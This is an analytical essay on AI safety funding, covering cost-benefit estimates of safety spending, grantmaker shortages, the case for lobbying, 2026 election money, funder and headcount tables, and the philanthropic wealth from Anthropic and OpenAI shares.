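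A separate model reaches a similar conclusion with even lower estimates of the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that even a society that accepted the low estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. They infer that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation compares a risky future with one where safety is certain, so the 10% measures what complete safety would be worth and doesn't show how much safety the money would buy.

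### Underfunded by a factor of 1,000?

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) brought Jones's paper to effective altruists in an EA Forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The post converted Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States alone, though 8% would actually be about $2.3 trillion. It compared this range with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concluded that America should be spending 3,000 to 15,000 times more.

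The figure of $100 million is probably much too low. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies $450 million to $750 million for the same year. One percent of American GDP is about 170 times the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which is about 54 times the 2026 amount. These more cautious targets are closer to 100 times expected funding than 1,000 times, and counting what companies and governments spend would narrow the gap further.

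Comparing Jones's totals with the grants that AI safety organisations receive is also strange, because what Americans "spent" on Covid-19 in his example was mostly output they lost by staying at home. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, and Jones lists slowing down among the possible strategies. If a society gave up 1% of GDP by developing AI more slowly, it might meet Jones's target without adding any safety researchers. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). That much is hard to dispute for anyone who takes the risk seriously and thinks money can reduce it.

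### What a shortfall means for a donor

Even a hundredfold shortfall wouldn't show that a donor's next $10,000 should go to AI safety, because societies underspend on many things. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) gives the example of asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper. She estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on learning to deflect asteroids, and guesses that this has halved the danger. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by about 12 in a million, at a cost of roughly $750,000 per American life saved. Jones's benchmark for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million. By that standard, asteroid defence is badly underfunded too, although 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted it to be a top priority for NASA.

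Chevalier suspects that each country leaves spending on extinction prevention to others, since a country that prevents extinction saves everyone and can't charge them for it. The same incentive would hold back spending on AI safety. It also applies to other global catastrophes, and Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports far more government spending to reduce the risks from nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Work on factory farming also has a tiny budget, though the problem affects around a trillion animals a year according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. All of these causes can be underfunded at once, so a donor still has to work out where the next dollar would do the most good.

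The commenter Midtermist12 made a related objection to the forum post. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective giving opportunities, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million value of a life in Jones's calculation. Midtermist12 concluded that the same money would save far more lives through global health, and with near certainty. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who use the standard value of a life and count only their own citizens. On that reading, the paper argues for government spending and isn't meant to rank causes for altruists.

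The factor of 2,000 isn't a fair measure of the difference because it compares the most an American agency would pay to save a life, $10 million, with what saving one costs, $5,000. AI safety might save lives for far less than $10 million each, just as vaccines do. To compare the two causes, a donor needs to know how much an extra dollar lowers the risk.

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on global health saves 200,000 people. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million, so global health spending saves more than 200 times as many lives in expectation. But on that curve the first billion is hardly more effective than the hundredth, because both are tiny next to GDP, so the comparison leaves out the diminishing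 returns that make neglectedness matter.

Jones's rougher assumption, that 1% more spending throughout the decade lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, allows for this. For a field that gets $1.85 billion a year, it implies that an extra $1 billion lowers a 1% risk of extinction by about 1 in 185,000. Global health is still the better use of the money, by a factor of almost five. If the risk is 5%, the reduction is about 1 in 37,000 and the two causes are roughly level, even without giving weight to future generations. Jones offers the 0.01% only as a plausible guess, and nobody has measured the true figure. A donor's choice between the causes depends far more on that figure than on whether society underspends by a factor of 50 or 5,000.

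More money could even make things worse. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that many people in the field accuse others in it of having increased the danger with badly thought-out projects. The commenter feared that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than spending nothing, depending on who controlled it. This is a reason to doubt that AI safety could quickly grow to the size of climate policy, but it's a much weaker objection to a donor adding $1 million to a carefully vetted project.

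Coefficient Giving has more direct evidence about the value of an additional donation. It said in October 2025 that it could typically find AI safety grants for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. Some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, don't suit Good Ventures, and others need a wider mix of donors to stay independent or credible. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it published this estimate. Several funders have since planned much larger budgets, so the best of these grants may already have been funded. The estimate also compares grants only within AI safety, so a donor undecided between AI safety and malaria nets would still need to know how cost-effective Good Ventures' marginal grants are.

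## The view that money is plentiful but people and political work are scarce

By 2026, some AI safety funders no longer described the field as short of money. They thought it lacked people who could find good projects and start new ones. Others agreed that research had plenty of money but said political work still got very little, because the largest funder couldn't or wouldn't pay for much of it. If both groups are right, particular parts of AI safety are now neglected, and a donor or job-seeker who looks only at the field's total budget will miss them.

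### A shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers find, check and recommend projects for donors to fund. Julian Hazell, who had just left a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full time for AI safety. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He also said Coefficient Giving regularly turned down promising proposals, or left them in a queue, because nobody had time to assess them properly.

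Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, made the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), an EA Forum post meant to attract applicants. He wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving's hiring page for the same round, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gives a lower figure, an average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker, but says that many move far more in their first year.

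If 30 to 60 people handle the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million, which is close to Muehlhauser's figure. But this average doesn't show how much one more grantmaker would add. Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, the millions that person would have handled usually sit in an account for another year. If waiting a year made the money, say, 20% less useful, delaying $30 million would be as bad as losing $6 million. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years would estimate a much larger loss.

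Much of the work Muehlhauser is hiring for is "active" grantmaking. Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for a gap in the field, sketches an organisation that would fill it and recruits a founder. His examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, and his team closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. Founders are scarce too. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser advertised for recruiters to find them, and expected too few qualified people to apply for that job as well.

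### Scott Alexander's five organisations

Replying to Muehlhauser, the blogger Scott Alexander couldn't see why a shortage of people would stop money from being spent. He named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well: METR and Apollo, which test advanced AI systems; Palisade, which researches and publicises their dangers; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. That would total $50 million, more than Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker's first year.

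Alexander sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it does more harm than good, SFF should stop.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five individually. He gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still have a funding gap:

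- It wants a wider mix of funders, and other funders' money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It only recently became able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or expansion, and nobody is free to do it.

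Only the last two reasons are shortages of grantmakers. Extra staff at Coefficient Giving can't help a group that needs money from somebody else, and can do little for one whose plans aren't good enough. Muehlhauser didn't say how often each reason applies, so it's unclear whether the money is unspent mostly because there are too few grantmakers or because projects need to be better. Julia Wise added that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

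As for SFF, Muehlhauser said he sometimes had private information that made him doubt a grantee, and that his team's new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking anyway. A commenter, Larks, suggested telling SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This seems like an easy way to get money to groups that Coefficient Giving likes but hasn't got round to.

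### Would more grantmakers help?

Muehlhauser's team had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. Coefficient Giving eventually received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted in the thread. It evidently has plenty of applicants but few who meet its standard. Robi Rahman asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up when a strong candidate declined. Muehlhauser replied that the remaining candidates often fall below the bar, and that managers' time is scarce too. But if a hire really moves $30 million, Coefficient Giving should be willing to accept somewhat weaker candidates or, as Rahman suggested, hire more managers. The main reason for caution is that a bad grant can do damage. One commenter cited Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

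Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the shortage by estimating how many AI safety workers there are for each grantmaker. He extrapolated McAleese's headcounts to about 1,400 full-time workers and assumed 50 grantmakers, which gives a ratio of 28 to one. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that don't need grants. cb, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought the headcount was too low and the ratio irrelevant, because what matters is how many people could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. Nobody seems to have counted those people. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and suggested that if projects are scarcer than money, some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

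Aaron Scher thought the value of additional grantmakers depended on whether active grantmaking works. If there were lots of money and lots of strong applicants, the existing grantmakers could lower their standards a little. He thought the field in 2026 had lots of money but few strong applicants, so more grantmakers would help mainly if they could bring good projects into existence. Muehlhauser says his team has had strong success at this but gives no figures.

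One of Coefficient Giving's favourite examples is the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to the project that became MATS. Students were already running that project on the side, so it is better evidence for funding small projects early than for thinking up an organisation and then finding someone to run it. Coefficient Giving also believes that as its technical grants grew, they continued to do about as much good per dollar. This gives Muehlhauser's view some support, because it suggests that more staff found more good projects.

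### Dependence on one funder

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in January 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder. He listed work and organizations that Good Ventures had stopped supporting or couldn't support well, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital minds, and groups associated with the rationalist community, such as LessWrong. He also listed many think tanks outside the United States, because they don't want to appear influenced by an American funder.

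Coefficient Giving agrees that this concentration is a problem. It admits that it was slow to increase its funding for technical safety research when progress in AI made that research more productive, and says it was glad that a smaller independent fund had been supporting some of it. It also notes that right-of-centre groups benefit from right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones.

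These gaps are a large part of why it estimates that outside donors have a two- to fivefold advantage. Some of that advantage comes from a kind of matching. Suppose a group wants no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. A dollar from another donor lets the group accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. The group does four units of good with the extra $2, while Good Ventures' dollar would have done one unit elsewhere, so the outside dollar adds three units.

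Coefficient Giving still had the estimate on its website in April 2026, apparently without a newer figure. By then other donors had become more important. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all causes, more than double the 2024 amount. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, but that their money was still scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. Outside donors therefore probably still have some advantage.

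### The case for funding lobbying

American tax law causes some of the gaps. Charities, including private foundations, come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to them, but they can't take part in election campaigns and can do only limited lobbying. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't fund campaigns or political action committees (PACs), and it can do very little to support lobbying. Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, but it can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, as long as social welfare remains its primary purpose.

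Sophie Kim argues in *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) that individual donors should therefore give to 501(c)(4)s. Kim says companies can ignore safety research that slows them down unless the law makes them use it. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Comparing a whole industry with one organisation exaggerates the gap, but the industry would have outspent even ten organisations of that size by more than 30 to one. As an example of what lobbying can do, Kim cites a bill that would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to certain other countries. It passed the Senate but died in negotiations after Nvidia lobbied against it.

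Losing the tax deduction by giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity matters less than it might seem. In Kim's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. Giving that $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would do more good overall if each dollar did more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. Since the start of 2026, donors have also been unable to deduct gifts up to the first 0.5% of their income. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 therefore loses no deduction by choosing a 501(c)(4).

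Kim's evidence about grants is weaker. Kim counted only three grants for policy work among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025, but a commenter, Oscar, listed several more. Coefficient Giving says its governance and policy team alone moved over $140 million that year. So policy work in general is not short of money, though lobbying may be.

Michael Dickens, who researches where to donate, replied that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than an organisation's legal status. Palisade and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, can both take tax-deductible gifts, but he said they were also short of money because most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction. Although Coefficient Giving couldn't find enough grantmakers, another reader with five or six years of lobbying experience in Britain had not found an employer and had seen only one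 or two suitable AI safety jobs in up to a year of looking.

### Dickens's review of the field

Dickens had already made the case for advocacy in a 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that wanted to find neglected projects. The review covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, according to its summary, but Dickens looked closely only at advocacy to reduce existential risk from AI and at ways to make advanced AI go well for animals. He read published work, talked to people in policy, and listed possible projects, noting who was already working on each and the arguments for and against it.

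He found seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, some with one full-time person or less on that work. He could name only three that drafted legislation, one of them mostly defunct. He argues that many legislators might sponsor a bill that somebody hands them, but few would write one. He also thinks most AI safety work suits a world where transformative AI is decades away, whereas he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at 25% to 75%. Talking to legislators could produce results sooner than building an academic field.

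The evidence that advocacy is neglected is fairly weak. Rethink Priorities wrote in the summary that, by quick estimates, funding for getting safety ideas adopted is less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. The most concrete number in the review is Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, from LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. If the two kinds of work were equally important and solvable, and returns were logarithmic, an additional advocate would do three times as much good as an additional researcher. That advantage is real but small compared with the differences between causes that made AI safety look so neglected.

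Dickens also chose advocacy partly because he already thought it was neglected, so his review can't show that it is more neglected than the areas he left out. He acknowledges that he has no background in policy and spent three months on the whole review, with only an hour on some topics. He considers digital minds and several other problems on MacAskill's list more neglected than AI misalignment, but set them aside because he saw almost no chance of solving them before transformative AI arrives. He says he is quite uncertain about that decision.

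He worried most about the objection that advocacy can backfire. He agrees that warnings about how powerful AI will be have encouraged people to build it, and wants advocates to talk about extinction and misalignment instead. His earlier research found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and he infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to do harm, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this.

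### Election money in 2026

Much more political money has arrived since then. Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (October 2026) that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that cycle's American elections. That is about 150 times the $310,000 in Kim's comparison, although campaign spending and lobbying are different. The $48 million is still less than 3% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

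AI companies' executives and investors have paid for election campaigns too, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors backed Leading the Future, while a rival network called Public First supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Some of Public First's spending may also be in Curi's total, so adding the two figures could count some money twice. After the November elections, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public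 First was not a neutral observer, and candidates lose for many reasons.

The extra money makes older advice less reliable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, wrote in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. Kim repeated the estimate without checking it. Candidates are now receiving tens of millions of dollars, so the next dollar may achieve less than it did when Stein-Perlman wrote. Campaign donations don't pay for drafting bills or visiting legislators between elections, so that work could still be short of money.

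### Donors with shares in AI companies

Many of the new donors will own part of an AI company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 after its co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the listing price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. Dustin Moskovitz, who created Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

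Anthropic's money could make AI safety less dependent on Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told an audience in July that he didn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. But *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* warns that the new donors may all favour the same things ("Moloch" is slang for a bad outcome that people's incentives produce without anyone wanting it). Anthropic's staff share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. Nobody would need to tell them to avoid groups that want to stop AI development, because enough of them might do so on their own.

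The post also considers the reply that Anthropic employs thousands of people with diverse views, and some may fund groups close to PauseAI, much as employees of drug companies donate to critics of the drug industry. Another reply is that government funding for AI safety is growing, which gives researchers another source of money. The post answers that donors can reshape a field without being unanimous, and that it remains to be seen whether they will converge.

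The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Curi reports that an OpenAI researcher was among the donors to candidates who favour regulation, and that an internal revolt helped persuade OpenAI's president to withdraw a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. So people at AI companies will sometimes oppose their own leaders. But a donor who supports regulation may not want to fund a campaign to shut down their employer's main business. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections.

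Some charities also remember counting on FTX grants that never came. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* considers Anthropic's money safer because the company has a real product and revenue. How employees give may matter more for political work. Pollard notes that Anthropic matches their gifts of shares. If an employee would lose both the match and the tax benefits by giving to a lobbying group, the group must be much more than 1.5 times as effective as a charity to be the better choice.

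## How much money and how many people now work on AI safety

Philanthropists expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025 and at least six times what they gave in 2022. The number of people in the field has grown much more slowly. The table gives the best available figures. It excludes spending by governments and AI companies, although the headcounts include some of their staff. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time.

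| Year | Philanthropic money | People (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200–300 million, perhaps half of it from FTX | 400 (up to 700 using the 2025 list) |
| 2024 | About $240 million from four funders | No count |
| 2025 | $566 million (plausible range $480–650 million) | 1,100 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion expected ($1.4 billion on cautious assumptions) | 1,400, by extrapolation |

One of the 2022 funding figures is Thomas Larsen's guess, and the other is the higher total that includes part of the spending on community building. The 2024 figure is the sum of $168 million from Coefficient Giving, $41 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about $30 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants. That sum omits several funders, but the $450 million to $750 million implied by Coefficient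 Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy is so much higher that the comparison must use a wider definition or include many more donors.

### Coefficient Giving's conflicting figures

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money expected in 2026, and its totals for a single year can differ by tens of millions of dollars. Its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with over $1 billion "on track" for 2026. The money is for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the institutions they work in.

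Manifund instead added up the 2025 grants on Coefficient Giving's website and got $409 million. Of that, $324 million came from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly. Some of the $85 million may have gone to work unrelated to AI.

The website also omits some of the largest grants, including $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical lab. In the autumn it showed about $287 million for 2026 across both funds, though Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. Totals for past years also change. The broader fund's 2025 figure fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

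The $351 million may leave out policy work. Coefficient Giving's governance and policy team directed over $140 million in 2025, and "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" doesn't obviously include that money. If the two amounts don't overlap, Coefficient Giving's 2025 total was about $490 million. Putting its lowest and highest possible figures into Manifund's table gives the range of $480 million to $650 million for the whole field.

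The $1 billion in Manifund's table for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, but the September post counts biosecurity separately, so AI work alone will probably reach $1 billion. Coefficient Giving gave biosecurity $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first eight or nine months of 2026. It gave AI between five and six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, and the ratio for 2026 looks slightly lower, at about five. For a donor who thinks that little government biodefence money addresses the worst risks, the case for funding AI safety over biosecurity may have weakened less than the growth in AI safety funding suggests.

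Some commitments also cover more than one year. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. If grantees spent each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next, they would spend about $680 million of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026, still 2.6 times what they would have spent in 2025.

### How firm the 2026 total is

Manifund's rows add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.852 billion for 2026. The "cautious" column below replaces planned amounts with better-supported ones.

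| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 | Cautious 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 60 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
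| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 27 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **1,441** |

Double counting is a minor problem. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes small grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and about $2 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money went through Lightcone Commons, a new platform whose evaluators advise several donors. Even if every dollar that BlueDot and Manifund grant also appeared in another row, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by only about $21 million, or 1%.

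The unmet targets matter much more. Longview aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but it has taken down the page that gave this target and now says only that the year will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its areas, which include animal welfare. Astralis, which pools money from European and other donors, had raised just over $60 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

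The cautious column counts Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, and Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation at the amounts they had reported by those dates. Its total is about $1.4 billion, so funding more than doubled even if many of the plans fail. The real increase is smaller, because the table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which had already made grants.

Funders can miss their targets entirely. The Navigation Fund, set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money seems never to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. However, Manifund's table also leaves out a few real contributions, such as $7 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and computing time that Nvidia values at $250 million over five years.

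### Counting people

Stephen McAleese's 2025 count is the most detailed. McAleese used web searches and Google's Gemini to find AI safety organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The list has 70 technical groups with 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), of whom 620 work at groups that are still active. Another 45 groups, with 489 FTEs, work on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The total is about 1,100, compared with 400 in McAleese's 2022 count.

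Part of this apparent near-threefold increase in three years comes from a longer list of organisations. Those on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for about 700 FTEs. That is too high for 2022 because it uses their 2025 staff numbers, while the original estimate of 400 is probably too low. The field therefore grew by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.8. The discrepancy is largest for non-technical work, where McAleese counted 100 people in 2022 but the groups on the 2025 list that already existed then account for about 290.

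Readers found both overcounts and omissions. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An academic in the field expected the omissions to matter more, because many university researchers work on AI safety without using that label or belonging to an AI safety organisation. The same reader thought Chinese research institutes were probably missing too.

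McAleese agreed that the count really covers people at AI safety organisations. It wouldn't include someone who splits their time between safety and other research on language models. Safety staff inside AI companies are also hard to count from websites. 80,000 Hours says that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, but it uses a broader definition, so its figure doesn't contradict the 1,100.

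Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. Marcus Abramovitch's figure of 1,400 only projects McAleese's numbers forward, and an earlier projection was too low. McAleese's old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but the new list has 620. Some organisations are growing faster than the historical trend of 21% a year in technical staff. BlueDot went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. The funders in Manifund's table have about 140 FTEs of their own, including operations staff, which is equal to more than a third of the whole field in the 2022 count.

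If the estimate of 1,400 workers is about right, philanthropic money per worker has risen from roughly $500,000 in 2025 to $1.3 million in 2026. The average researcher is not paid that much. The money includes commitments for later years, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to ask for more computing power as well as higher salaries. Governments and companies pay some of the workers, so the amount per philanthropically funded worker is higher still.

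How much less neglected AI safety has become therefore depends on whether an altruist is offering money or work. Since 2022, neglectedness has fallen by a factor of six to nine measured in dollars, but only two to three and a half measured in people. Someone choosing a career shouldn't assume that the field has become as crowded for workers as it has for donors. The slower growth in people also fits funders' complaint that good staff are scarcer than money.

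### The new AI fortunes

All these sums are small next to the charitable wealth that AI companies have created on paper. Very little of it has reached any charity, and almost none of it is reserved for AI safety. The Anthropic figures in the next table use the company's November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value | Status in late 2026 | Reserved for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion (end of 2025) | $1 billion approved, hundreds of millions paid | Part of one programme |
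| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable for giving | No |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | Most shares locked up until spring 2027 | No, staff choose |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Revocable, recipients undecided | No |

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of the about $41 million it gave in grants that year, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. This is why Manifund's table has a zero for 2025.

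The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. A larger commitment of $25 billion, for curing diseases and AI resilience, has no deadline (Fortune, 2026). By late September the Foundation had approved over $750 million in grants and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, gives newer totals of $1 billion approved over eight months and hundreds of millions paid.

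Most of the approved money is for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, but also the effects of AI on children and defence against biological threats. Even if all $130 million in resilience grants counted as AI safety, it would be less than a thousandth of the Foundation's assets.

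*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels for Anthropic's money. The company has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, into its Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, which the company matches three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. At about $95 a share, the staff pledges were worth some $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion. Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction now and choose charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could take years to reach a working charity.

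The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is the largest of the three and the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued them using the company's last private share price. Less than a month later, the same pledges were worth $112 billion.

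AI safety may not get much from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. Its examples of uses for the Fund are donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic also rules out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the Fund won't relieve the shortage of money for lobbying. The company has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

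The individual donors could matter more. Pollard cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double the funding expected in 2026. Many of these donors work in AI and worry about its risks, so 5% doesn't seem far-fetched, but charities in global health and animal welfare are also approaching them.

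### The FTX precedent

AI safety has counted on a fortune like this before. When Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the field lost about half its funding, if Larsen's guess is right. The four funders with known figures for 2024 gave about $240 million in total that year, so other donors may have taken two years to fill the gap.

A fall in Anthropic's share price alone wouldn't harm the prospects for AI safety much. If the price dropped by 90%, the three Anthropic channels would still hold about $25 billion, more than 13 times what the whole field expects to receive this year. The greater danger is that organisations hire people in expectation of grants that donors later delay, withdraw or redirect.

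Some of that expansion has begun. Coefficient Giving says it is scaling up partly because it expects a wave of new philanthropy and wants organisations to be ready. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so this makes sense if the money comes. If it doesn't, they will have larger payrolls and still depend on the same few funders.

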